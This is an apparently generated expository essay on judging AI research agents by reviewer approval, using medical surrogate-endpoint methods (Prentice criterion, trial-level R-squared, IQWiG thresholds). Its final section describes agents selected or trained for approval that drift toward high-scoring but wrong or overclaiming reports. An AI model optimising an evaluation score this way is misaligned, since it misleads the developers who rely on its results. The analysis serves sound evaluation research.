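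A developer choosing between two agents mostly wants to know which is better, and can tolerate a surrogate that gets the size of the difference wrong. The surrogate paradox occurs when the surrogate gets the direction of the difference wrong. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) formally defines the paradox for cases where improving the surrogate would itself improve the outcome on average. It shows that several established criteria, including one much stricter than Prentice's, don't rule the paradox out.

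The stricter criterion requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Even then, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome. Suppose 100 patients take a drug for extra heartbeats. In 60 of them, the drug stops extra beats that were harmless. In the other 40, who had no extra beats before, it causes them, and 20 of these patients die as a result. The number of patients with extra beats has fallen from 60 to 40, which looks like an improvement because extra beats are harmful on average. Doctors who can't tell the two kinds of patient apart will see only that improvement. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to unobserved differences of this kind.

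The statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three possible causes, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents as questions to ask about a surrogate. The treatment may do harm by a route other than the surrogate, as torcetrapib did. Something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, making their association misleading. Or, as with the imaginary drug, the treatment may improve the surrogate mainly in people who don't benefit from the improvement.

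Some conditions rule out the paradox, and some of these can be checked with ordinary trial data. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes two conditions that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2011. Applied to research reports, the first is that, for at least one of the agents, the share of correct reports never falls as the score rises. The second is that, at every score, the new agent's reports are correct at least as often as the old agent's. If both hold and the new agent's scores are higher across the whole distribution, it can't be less accurate than the old one. The agent with the 62% approval rate fails the second condition because its reports are correct less often than the old agent's, both among approved reports and among rejected ones (15.8% against 16.4%). *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes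 other conditions that need only observed data, but those data must include the true outcome, so a developer can't check such conditions from approval alone.

These conditions protect only the average outcome. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which a treatment satisfies the Prentice criterion, improves the average outcome and worsens nobody's surrogate, but leaves 23.5% of people worse off. Warfarin has a similar problem in practice, since it prevents strokes but causes serious bleeding in some patients. An agent could similarly get better at most tasks and much worse at a few, so developers should also check correctness separately for each kind of task.

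### Principal stratification

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different method, principal stratification, which sorts patients by what the surrogate would be under each treatment. One group might be patients whose blood pressure would be normal with or without the drug, and another might be patients whose blood pressure would be normal only with it. Roberts, Elliott and Taylor explain in *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) that a surrogate is good if the treatment has no average effect on the outcome in groups where it doesn't change the surrogate, and does have an effect in groups where it does.

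A patient in a trial usually gets only one of the treatments, so researchers don't know which group the patient belongs to and have to rely on assumptions. A developer, by contrast, can give both agents the same task and have reviewers judge both reports. The developer can then check whether the two agents' reports are equally often correct on the tasks where both won approval. These groups of tasks will be a little noisy, since an agent may write a different report if it repeats a task.

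### Approval as a reading of the report

Approval isn't on the causal path to the outcome, unlike the ideal medical surrogate described in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) make a similar point about AI judges in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where they treat the judge's score and the expert's label as parallel measurements of the same response.

Approval works more like a diagnostic test. A pregnancy test can tell you which of two groups has more pregnant women in it, provided that it is equally accurate in both. The same arithmetic works for research reports. If a share $p$ of an agent's reports is correct, its approval rate is

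$$a = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

where Se is the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of correct reports they approve) and Sp is their specificity (the share of incorrect reports they reject). If both are the same for the two agents, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

$$a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}} = (\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1)(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

The multiplier is positive whenever reviewers approve a larger share of correct reports than of incorrect ones. The more accurate agent then has the higher approval rate, although chance can reverse the order in a small sample.

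Suppose that the new agent's reports are in fact 75% correct and that reviewers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for both agents. The new agent's approval rate is

$$0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 68.75\%$$

which is 8.5 points higher than the old agent's. The real improvement is 10 points, and the multiplier is 0.85. Approval understates the improvement but gets its direction right.

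Even so, the Prentice criterion fails.

| Share of reports that are correct | Old agent (65% correct) | New agent (75% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Among approved reports | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Among rejected reports | 16.4% | 24.0% |

A rejected report is more likely to be correct if the new agent wrote it, because the new agent writes more correct reports and reviewers reject a tenth of them. With the same linear adjustment as before, approval explains only 66% of the improvement. Approval also fails the principal stratification test, because on some tasks reviewers approved both agents' reports but only the new agent's was correct, so correctness improved without any change in the verdict. A developer who insisted on any of these medical standards would reject approval as a measure, even though it ranks the agents correctly.

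Fallible reviewers can't satisfy both the Prentice criterion and equal error rates when the agents differ in correctness. Under the Prentice criterion, the gap in correctness equals the gap in approval times $k$. Under equal error rates, the gap in approval equals the gap in correctness times $\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$. Both multipliers are less than 1 unless the verdicts are perfect, so each gap would have to be smaller than the other, which is impossible.

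For numerical scores, the equivalent of equal error rates is that the two agents' correct reports must have the same average score, and so must their incorrect reports. The fluent agent whose average score rose from 5 to 6.8 violated this condition because its correct and incorrect reports both scored 2 points higher than the old agent's.

### Error rates that differ between agents

When reviewers are more accurate with one agent than with the other, the equation gains two terms. Schultzberg derives it for AI judges:

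$$a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}} = (\text{Se}_{\text{old}} + \text{Sp}_{\text{old}} - 1)(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) + (\text{Se}_{\text{new}} - \text{Se}_{\text{old}})\,p_{\text{new}} - (\text{Sp}_{\text{new}} - \text{Sp}_{\text{old}})(1 - p_{\text{new}})$$

Only 60% of the new agent's reports are correct, and this drop in correctness lowers approval by 4.25 points. Reviewers' specificity is also 15 points lower for the new agent, which raises approval by 6 points because 40% of its reports are incorrect. The net effect is the misleading gain of 1.75 points. If reviewers had approved fewer than about 15.6% of the new agent's incorrect reports, approval would have fallen and the developer would have drawn the right conclusion.

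A good change can look bad in the same way. In Schultzberg's example, a change improves the true quality of a system's outputs by 2 points. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new outputs, perhaps because of their style, the measured effect is −0.25 points. Most improvements are small, so very little bias is needed to reverse their sign.

Scoring more reports makes the estimated approval gap more precise but doesn't reduce the bias, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

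The risk depends on the kind of change. Schultzberg notes that language models tend to favour their own text, so a developer who switches an agent to the model that does the scoring should expect the error rates to differ. A small edit to the agent's instructions is less likely to cause this, but one that makes the agent proofread its reports could change the mix of errors by removing only those that reviewers notice.

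### Testing the error rates with labelled reports

A developer comparing two agents should test whether the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. To do this, the developer draws a random sample of reports from each agent and has people label each one correct or incorrect without knowing the verdict or which agent wrote it. The sample has to include rejected reports, because approved ones alone can't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

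Suppose the developer checks 200 reports from each of the two agents in the original example. The results might look like this.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports in the sample | 130 | 120 |
| Approved among them | 117 (90%) | 108 (90%) |
| Incorrect reports in the sample | 70 | 80 |
| Approved among them | 4 (6%) | 16 (20%) |

Reviewers' false approval rate is about 14 percentage points higher for the new agent (95% confidence interval 4 to 25), which is enough reason to distrust the rise in approval.

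There is an obvious objection to this test. If the developer has labelled reports from both agents, why not just compare how many are correct and ignore approval? For a single decision, that comparison is indeed the most direct evidence. But in this sample the new agent is 5 points less accurate with a margin of error of more than 9 points, so the labels alone can't settle which agent is better. They do settle that the approval rates are misleading. The developer can also combine the labels with the verdicts on thousands of unlabelled reports, by solving the equation for the approval rate:

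$$p = \frac{a + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Using the evaluator's error rates on the new agent's reports, an approval rate of 62% implies that 60% of those reports are correct. Using its error rates on the old agent's reports would give 67.1% instead. The corrected figure depends on estimated error rates, so the developer has to include the uncertainty in those estimates when reporting it.

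If the test finds no difference, that doesn't prove the error rates are equal, for the same reason that a small trial can't prove the Prentice criterion. It is more useful to ask how large a difference the data still allow. Schultzberg proves that if neither sensitivity nor specificity differs between the agents by more than $d$, then the difference distorts the approval gap by at most $d$. Suppose the developer can rule out differences of more than 3 points. An approval gap of 8.5 points then implies a real improvement of between

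$$\frac{8.5-3}{0.85} \approx 6.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{8.5+3}{0.85} \approx 13.5$$

points, before allowing for chance. A gap of 1.75 points would imply nothing about which agent is better. Ruling out differences that small would take thousands of labelled reports from each agent, so it is seldom worth reading much into a small rise in approval.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a test of whether scores correctly predict a new system's quality on average. They use labelled outputs from one system to learn what quality each score implies, apply this to the new system's scores, and check the predictions on a few of its outputs. This is a weaker requirement than the Prentice criterion, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In a trial on 4,961 chatbot prompts, the predictions held for three new versions of a system but failed for one that was deliberately unhelpful, and the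 test detected the failure. GPT-5 supplied the "expert" labels, so the experiment shows that the method can detect when two models' judgements diverge, but not whether it works for correctness.

For the agent that is 60% correct, their method would predict 66.4%, and a large enough sample would expose the error. But the method would also raise an alarm about the agent that is 75% correct, for which it predicts 71.9%, even though approval ranks that agent correctly. That alarm is justified if the developer wants to publish the agent's accuracy, but unnecessary if the developer only wants to know which agent is better.

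### Which medical criteria transfer

Prentice suggested in passing that researchers could use a later measurement as a surrogate for an earlier outcome that is hard to measure, and he thought that his criterion for medical surrogates would apply there too. Approval and correctness fit that description quite well, so the criterion may apply to them even though approval doesn't cause correctness.

If error rates are the same for both agents, their approval rates differ exactly when their correctness differs, so a test for a difference in approval is a valid test for a difference in correctness. Approval then meets Prentice's definition of a surrogate, even though it fails the criterion he offered for checking it. That criterion is a sufficient condition, and equal error rates are also sufficient when the surrogate is only a measurement of the outcome.

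The Prentice criterion is still the right one for people who see only approved reports. They care less about which agent has the higher approval rate than about whether an approved report is as trustworthy as it was last month, which the criterion requires. They would have good reason to complain about the agent whose approved reports went from 97.1% correct to 87.1%. The agent that improved to 75% correct also violates the criterion, but its approved reports are slightly more reliable than before, so these readers have no reason to complain about it.

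The requirement that a surrogate lie on the causal path doesn't apply here, and a low proportion explained is no reason to reject approval. But Prentice insisted that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments, and that applies in full. Equal error rates for two agents are evidence only about those two agents. The next change could alter the mix of errors again, so a developer who wants to judge future changes by approval alone needs evidence from many past changes. The surrogate paradox can also occur, but it is easier to guard against here. In medicine, the harm can come from any effect of the drug on the body, whereas a wrong ranking of agents can come only from chance or from error rates that differ between them, and a developer can measure both.

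## Testing whether gains in approval predict gains in correctness

A developer can test whether gains in approval predict gains in correctness by comparing past changes the way statisticians compare medical trials. If the drugs that improved a surrogate most also improved survival most, the surrogate is a reasonable guide to the next drug of the same kind. Trial-level surrogacy is the extent to which effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true outcome across trials.

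### One pair of effects from each trial

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed the usual method. Each randomised trial gives one pair of numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\Delta_S$, and its effect on the true outcome, $\Delta_T$. Researchers plot one point per trial, fit a line and calculate the trial-level R-squared:

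$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_S, \Delta_T)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_S)\,\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_T)}$$

This is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. If it is 1, every trial lies on the line, and the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. If it is 0, the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome. Trials of useless and harmful drugs are informative too, because they also show whether the two effects rise and fall together.

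The team tried this on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true outcome was survival. Four trials give too few data points, so the team treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave 50 points. The R-squared was 0.94, and they concluded that time to progression could replace survival. The replacement wouldn't save much time, since most patients died within a year of progression.

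That figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Some hospitals had only two patients, so many of the differences between hospitals must be due to luck, and both effects came from the same patients. If a hospital happened to give one treatment to its fitter patients, those patients would have gone longer without progression and also lived longer, so the hospital's point would fall near the line whatever the drugs did. A second model, which separates luck from real differences between hospitals, gave an R-squared of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017.

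Buyse and colleagues also looked at a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, in which patients gradually lose their sight. They asked whether the change in eyesight after six months could stand in for the change after a year. Across 36 centres the R-squared was 0.69, which they considered too low, even though the surrogate was the same measurement as the outcome, taken six months earlier. Predicted approval is much less directly related to correctness.

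### Patients and trials

A surrogate can closely track the outcome across patients and still predict treatment effects only moderately well. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues, 2024) measured both relationships in a slow-growing blood cancer. On the main patient-level measure, time without progression correlated with survival at more than 0.9. Across 21 treatment comparisons, the correlation between effects on progression and effects on survival was only 0.75 (R-squared 0.56), possibly because good second and third treatments can rescue patients whose first treatment failed. A better first treatment may therefore delay progression without lengthening many lives.

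The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.76 for that correlation. The standard formula gives this interval for 8,065 observations, the number of patients. But the correlation is across 21 treatment comparisons, and for 21 observations the formula gives 0.47 to 0.89. A developer who checks 2,400 reports from 12 changes could easily make the same mistake, because those reports yield only 12 observations of how gains in approval relate to gains in correctness.

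### The surrogate threshold effect and the German cut-offs

Even a well-estimated R-squared doesn't establish whether a surrogate is good enough. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, recount two objections. The first is that it isn't clear what value below 1 should be sufficient. The second is that unless the value is exactly 1, a prediction from the surrogate stays uncertain however many patients the new trial enrols, whereas measuring the true outcome gives a more precise estimate as the trial grows.

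The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can infer a non-zero effect on the outcome at a stated confidence. To find it, they draw a prediction band around the fitted line and find where the band's less favorable edge crosses zero benefit. If the relationship is weak or there are few trials, the band is wide and a drug has to improve the surrogate a lot. If the edge never crosses zero, no improvement in the surrogate is large enough to infer a benefit.

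Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of drugs, combined this idea with cut-offs for the correlation between effects. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposes rules that come to this when the validation study is of high quality:

| 95% confidence interval for the correlation | Surrogate's validity | What counts as proof of a benefit to patients |
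|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.85 | Established | A statistically significant effect on the surrogate |
| Entirely below 0.7 | Refuted | No effect on the surrogate is enough |
| Anything else | Unclear | An effect whose whole 95% interval lies beyond the surrogate threshold effect |

An unclear effect can still receive the weaker label "indication" if only its 80% interval lies beyond the threshold. Poorer validation studies lead to weaker conclusions in every case.

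The upper cut-off is hard to exceed. By the standard formula, doing so takes at least 15 trials if the observed correlation is 0.95, and at least 86 if it is 0.90. If a developer measured gains in approval and correctness for 12 changes and found a correlation of 0.90, the confidence interval would run from 0.67 to 0.97, so validity would remain unclear. When IQWiG reviewed 21 publications on surrogates in colon and breast cancer, none consistently met recognised standards of quality, and most left validity unclear.

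The cut-offs are conventions, and IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) found in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* that European guidance also uses 0.85, but that there is still no international consensus.

Some surrogates do much better than this. The rate at which kidney function declines became an accepted surrogate for kidney failure, with an R-squared of 0.97 (interval 0.82 to 1.00) across 66 trials (Taylor et al.). A close relationship is plausible because patients can't reach kidney failure without losing kidney function. But the outcome combined dialysis or transplant with large declines in measured kidney function, so the surrogate and the outcome partly rest on the same measurement, which accounts for some of the agreement. The same would happen if a developer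 used reviewers' comments to decide which reports were correct.

### A threshold for breast cancer drugs

In *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019) applied the German rules to a common type of metastatic breast cancer to learn whether a drug's effect on progression could stand in for its effect on survival. They found 16 suitable trials with 5,324 patients. Their affiliations include Pfizer, which sells one of the drugs in the analysis.

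Each trial reported one hazard ratio for progression and one for survival. A hazard ratio of 0.60 for progression means that, at any given time, patients on the new treatment progress or die at 60% of the rate of patients in the comparison group, so lower is better. The correlation between the two sets of hazard ratios was 0.72, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.90. That falls in the unclear category, so Lux and colleagues calculated a threshold of 0.60. Under the rule, we can conclude that a drug also prolongs survival if the whole confidence interval for its progression hazard ratio lies below 0.60.

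Only one of the 16 trials, BOLERO-2, meets this condition. Adding everolimus to patients' hormone treatment gave a hazard ratio for progression of 0.45 (interval 0.38 to 0.54), from which the rule would have predicted a significant survival benefit. But the hazard ratio for survival was 0.89 (interval 0.73 to 1.10), so the trial didn't show that patients lived longer. The drug may still have prolonged some lives, since later treatments can obscure a difference in survival.

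The threshold also depended heavily on which trials were included. It was 0.75 for the six trials of patients receiving their first treatment for advanced disease. There was no threshold for the ten trials that included previously treated patients, among them BOLERO-2, because the pessimistic edge of the band never crossed zero benefit.

### The risk that a change does harm

The method can be applied to research agents by treating each change to the agent as a trial. The developer runs the agent with and without the change on randomly assigned tasks, then records the differences in average score and in the share of correct reports. Schultzberg works out how to use such pairs of differences for AI products, where the score comes from an offline evaluation and the outcome from an A/B test, a randomised comparison on real users.

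He starts from the decision. A developer sees that a new change raised the score by $x$ and wants to know the probability that it didn't improve the outcome:

$$P(\Delta_T \le 0 \mid x)$$

Whether a gain in approval predicts a gain in correctness depends on the kind of change as well as on the score, so the developer has to learn this from past changes of the same kind. The model's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the recorded changes.

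The model then assumes that true effects on the score and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, so that the best prediction of the outcome is a straight line:

$$m(x) = \mu_T + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_S,\Delta_T)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_S)+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the average effects of past changes, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard error of the measured gain in score. A noisier score makes the line flatter, because a large measured gain is then more likely to be partly luck. The probability of no benefit is

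$$P(\Delta_T \le 0 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance of true effects around the line and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Schultzberg's example is a customer-support agent. An AI judge scores its replies, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem is really solved. The average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05 points. True effects vary from change to change with standard deviations of 2 points for the score and 0.3 points for the outcome, the R-squared is 0.6, and the standard error of a measured gain in score is 1 point. The formulas then give these results:

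| Measured gain in score (points) | Predicted gain in outcome (points) | Probability that the change doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4% |

### Accept, reject or test

If the developer will tolerate a 10% risk of harm, they adopt changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points without a test. Changes that lower it by 3.02 points or more have at most a 10% chance of being beneficial, so the developer drops them. The developer tests everything in between. The upper limit is a surrogate threshold effect, though it bounds the probability of harm rather than requiring a statistically significant benefit.

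Even a fairly good surrogate leaves most changes in the middle.

| True R-squared | Gain needed to accept (points) | Accepted | Rejected | Sent to a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

The 10% risk applies to a change that only just meets the limit. Most accepted changes exceed it, so with an R-squared of 0.6 only about 5% of accepted changes do not help. Scoring more outputs lowers the limit a little by reducing the standard error of the gain in score. Halving that error lowers the limit from 2.94 to 2.36 points, while doubling it raises the limit to 5.18.

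Schultzberg assumes a normal distribution for convenience and doesn't argue that real changes follow it. In his simulations, the rule still worked when effects were somewhat more extreme than a normal distribution predicts. The rule would go wrong, however, if the relationship were curved. For instance, an agent that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, but its approval score can still rise.

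### Two kinds of surrogacy that don't imply each other

Schultzberg's proof that the Prentice criterion doesn't guarantee trial-level surrogacy is a counterexample. Each change raises the average score by 1 or 2 points and, whatever the gain, is equally likely to raise or lower the true outcome by 1 point. Within any one comparison, the outcome depends only on the score and random noise. Once you know the score, knowing which version produced it doesn't help you predict the outcome, so the criterion holds. But in half of the comparisons, higher scores go with worse outcomes, so a developer who adopts a change after seeing a 2-point gain still has a 50% chance of making the true outcome worse.

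Something similar could happen with research reports if reviewers reward confident conclusions. Depending on what was changed, the most confident reports might be those with the best evidence or those that overclaim most.

Conversely, the criterion can fail in every comparison even when the trial-level relationship is perfect. Suppose every change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, so the gain in score perfectly predicts the gain in outcome. Suppose also that individual scores and outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to each other. If two outputs have the same score, the one from the better version will then tend to have the better outcome, because the score is only a noisy measure of the change's effect. Approval behaves much like this when reviewers make errors at the same rate for both versions.

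### What noise does to the relationship

The pairs in a developer's records are estimates, and the errors in them make the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the variance in measured effects is real. For the outcome, true effects have a variance of 0.09 and measurement error adds another 0.09, so only 50% is real. The R-squared that the developer observes is

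$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

A developer might well abandon a score with an R-squared of 0.24, although its true value is 0.6.

The developer can correct for the noise by subtracting its variance from the observed variance of each effect. The size of the errors is roughly known, because the standard error of each effect follows from the number of reports behind it. Subtracting 1 from the observed variance of 5 and 0.09 from the observed variance of 0.18 recovers the true variances, 4 and 0.09. If the errors in the two effects are unrelated, the covariance needs no correction, and the R-squared returns to 0.6.

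The corrected figure is about right on average but imprecise. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected figure was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected one was too high by 0.03 on average, but it was typically off by about 0.17 in either direction.

The correction can make the estimate worse if the two errors are correlated, as with the ovarian cancer hospitals. A developer who scores and reruns the same 200 reports has this problem. If the new version happens to get the easier tasks, its reports will probably score higher and also be correct more often. With an error correlation of 0.3, a true R-squared of 0.6 comes out as 0.86. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes out as 0.98, and the share of accepted changes that don't help rises to 11.6%, above the promised 10%. The developer can avoid this by measuring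 the gain in score on one batch of reports and the gain in correctness on another.

Selective records can also make the relationship between gains in approval and gains in correctness look too strong. Developers often check a change properly only if it has already raised the score, so the records contain a narrow range of gains. Although this would be expected to make the relationship look weaker, the remaining variation can be smaller than the noise the developer subtracts, which produces an impossible result that the standard fix turns into a perfect relationship. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R-squared of 0.6 comes out as 1. A developer who knows exactly which changes the earlier rule excluded can correct for this, but it is easier to check some unpromising changes too.

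### The test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on randomly chosen visitors. After he removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, 183 comparisons remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it conveyed what readers would get, rather than withholding the point to attract clicks. The outcome was how often people clicked.

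The corrected R-squared was 0.023. Measurement error doesn't explain so low a figure, since it would have reduced the true value by only about a third. To accept a change, the rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to a test.

The score's poor performance is unsurprising, because the model gave higher scores to headlines that don't tease, and teasing is a well-known way to get clicks. The result shows that the rule rejects a score that doesn't predict the outcome. It provides little evidence about scores designed to predict the outcome. The rule also accepted no changes, so the test can't show how often the changes it accepts are mistakes.

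Predicted approval is aimed only partly at correctness, since reviewers also reward novelty and good writing. If gains in a score don't predict gains in correctness, a developer could try a different score. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues show in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) that a score fitted to predict outcomes can be a poor guide to treatment effects, and they propose fitting it to the effects instead.

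### Pooling different kinds of change

Combining all of a developer's past changes to get more pairs can produce a spurious relationship. In the earlier example, edits to an agent's instructions and switches of its underlying model gave an R-squared of 0.81 when combined, although there was no relationship within either class.

Schultzberg simulated a less extreme case, in which the R-squared was 0.72 for one class, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two pooled. When he set the rule for a 5% risk and applied it to the second class, it accepted 9.8% of the changes, and 10.6% of those didn't help. A rule fitted to that class alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to a test.

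Cancer researchers have met the same problem with real drugs. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) recounts that in advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on progression predicted their effects on survival well across trials of modern chemotherapy. The relationship was weaker in a later analysis that added drugs targeting particular molecules in tumours.

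Yet variety can also help. Buyse and colleagues argue that if the relationship stays the same across different patients, treatments and study designs, researchers can be more confident that it will hold in the next trial. Variety is still a danger if a developer assumes the classes are alike, so the benefit depends on comparing them. A developer can fit a separate line to each class and test whether the slopes differ, or fit one line to some of the changes and check whether it predicts the rest.

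If each class has only a few changes, separate lines will be very uncertain. Papanikos and colleagues propose a compromise in which each class has its own slope, but the model pulls the slopes towards a common average. One version allows a class that looks different to keep its own slope. With this method, a developer could use 40 changes to the order of an agent's steps to help estimate the slope for 15 edits to its instructions, if the two kinds of change turned out to behave alike.

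None of this helps with classes the developer hasn't noticed. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to an unidentified group in which the score was a poor guide. The estimated R-squared was close to the true value for the whole mixture, but 26% of accepted changes didn't help, rather than the promised 10%.

### What 100 pairs would take

The BMJ's trial and the planted-error benchmarks for AI reviewers don't provide pairs of this kind, because they tested reviewers on fixed sets of papers. Si and colleagues' comparison of human and AI ideas comes closer, but it provides only one pair, and both numbers are ratings. A developer can make its own pairs and use the illustrative protocol for 1,000 reports a week to estimate the cost.

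Suppose that rerunning a report costs at most $16 in computing, and that engineers check the code of one report in ten, or 20 reports a week. Half of the reports are correct, and the true effects of the changes on correctness have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The true R-squared is 0.6 (a correlation of 0.77). Scoring costs little, so we generously assume that the developer measures gains in score without error on separate batches of reports.

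| Design | Reports rerun | Computing | Engineers' time | Approximate 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, with 100 reports from each version | 20,000 | $320,000 | 100 weeks | 0.48 to 1 |
| 100 changes, with 100 reports each and 1,000 from one shared old version | 11,000 | $176,000 | 55 weeks | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| 100 changes, with 400 reports from each version | 80,000 | $1,280,000 | 400 weeks | 0.61 to 0.90 |
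| 400 changes, with 100 reports from each version | 80,000 | $1,280,000 | 400 weeks | 0.63 to 0.90 |

The most worthwhile way to reduce the work is to compare every change with the same 1,000 reports from the old version. If those reports happen to be unusually good, every change looks slightly worse by the same amount. Such chance variation moves the line relating gains in correctness to gains in score up or down, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, but doesn't change its slope or how closely the changes follow it. The developer has to allow for this shift when setting a threshold. The developer also has to test all 100 changes on the same version of the agent rather than adopting improvements along the way.

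Finding 100 comparable changes may be harder than paying for them, but they needn't be improvements. The developer can include edits it would never adopt, such as deleting the instruction to repeat a failed experiment, as long as they work similarly to the changes it will later judge.

With any of these designs, the surrogate would remain in IQWiG's unclear category, so the developer would need a threshold. A threshold estimated from 100 pairs may let through more unhelpful changes than intended. Schultzberg simulated records of 100 changes, aiming for at most 5% of accepted changes to be unhelpful. The actual share exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulations and reached 16.8% in the worst one. With 400 changes, it exceeded 5% in only 6% of simulations. A developer with 100 pairs should therefore set a stricter target than the risk it is willing to accept.

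The expense could still be worthwhile, because direct checks of a single change are imprecise. Under the same assumptions, the results of rerunning 100 reports from each version explain only a third of the variation in true effects on correctness, while the score explains 60%. To match the score, the developer would have to rerun 300 reports from each version, at $9,600 per change. The $176,000 design would therefore recover its computing costs after about 18 further changes of the same kind. But if the true R-squared were only 0.2, the score would be a worse guide than rerunning 100 reports from each version.

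## What happens when research is selected or trained for approval

Most of the evidence so far comes from reports that were neither selected for a high score nor written by an agent trained to get one. A developer who trusts a score will want to keep the highest-scoring reports or train the agent to write more like them. Either step changes which reports get high scores, so a score that works on ordinary reports can fail on the ones the developer uses.

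### One bad report in a hundred

Suppose an agent writes 100 reports on the same task, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Ninety-nine reports in 100 are ordinary. Half of these are correct, and every correct one outscores every incorrect one. The remaining 1 report in 100 is wrong but outscores every ordinary report, perhaps because a bug has produced a spectacular result.

A developer who tests this score on random reports will be delighted with it, since it ranks a correct report above an incorrect one 98% of the time. A single random report is one of the spectacular errors only 1% of the time. The best of 100 is one whenever the batch contains at least one, and the chance of that is

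$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

| Reports to choose from | Chance that the top scorer is a spectacular error | Chance that the top scorer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 74% |
| 6 | 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 30 | 26% | 74% |
| 70 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |

Choosing from a few reports helps a lot, and the benefit peaks at six reports. It is gone by 70, and at 100 the developer would do better to pick a report at random.

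If errors are rarer, the problem still appears once the developer selects from enough reports. If 1 report in 1,000 is a spectacular error, a validation sample of 200 reports will contain none of them 82% of the time, but the top-scoring report of 1,000 will still be one 63% of the time. The problem is milder for the developer with 1,000 reports a week when errors are 1 in 100, because the top 20 reports will include about ten of them. Staff who read those 20 will find the errors, but if the developer publishes the 20 unread, about half of what it publishes will be wrong.

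Training against a score works like repeated selection. If each new version of the agent learned to write exactly the kind of report that scored highest out of ten from the previous version, 90% of its reports would be correct after one round and 37% after two. Almost none would be correct after three, because three rounds of best-of-ten selection are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000. The average score would rise every round, so a developer who checked correctness only after the first would have good reason to continue. Real training reproduces the highest-scoring reports less exactly than this.

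### Scores that are merely noisy

Many flaws in a score are much less dangerous than this. Suppose the score equals a report's true quality $X$ plus random noise $Z$ that has nothing to do with quality. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, the expected quality of a report with score $s$ is

$$E[X \mid s] = E[X] + \big(s - E[X]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

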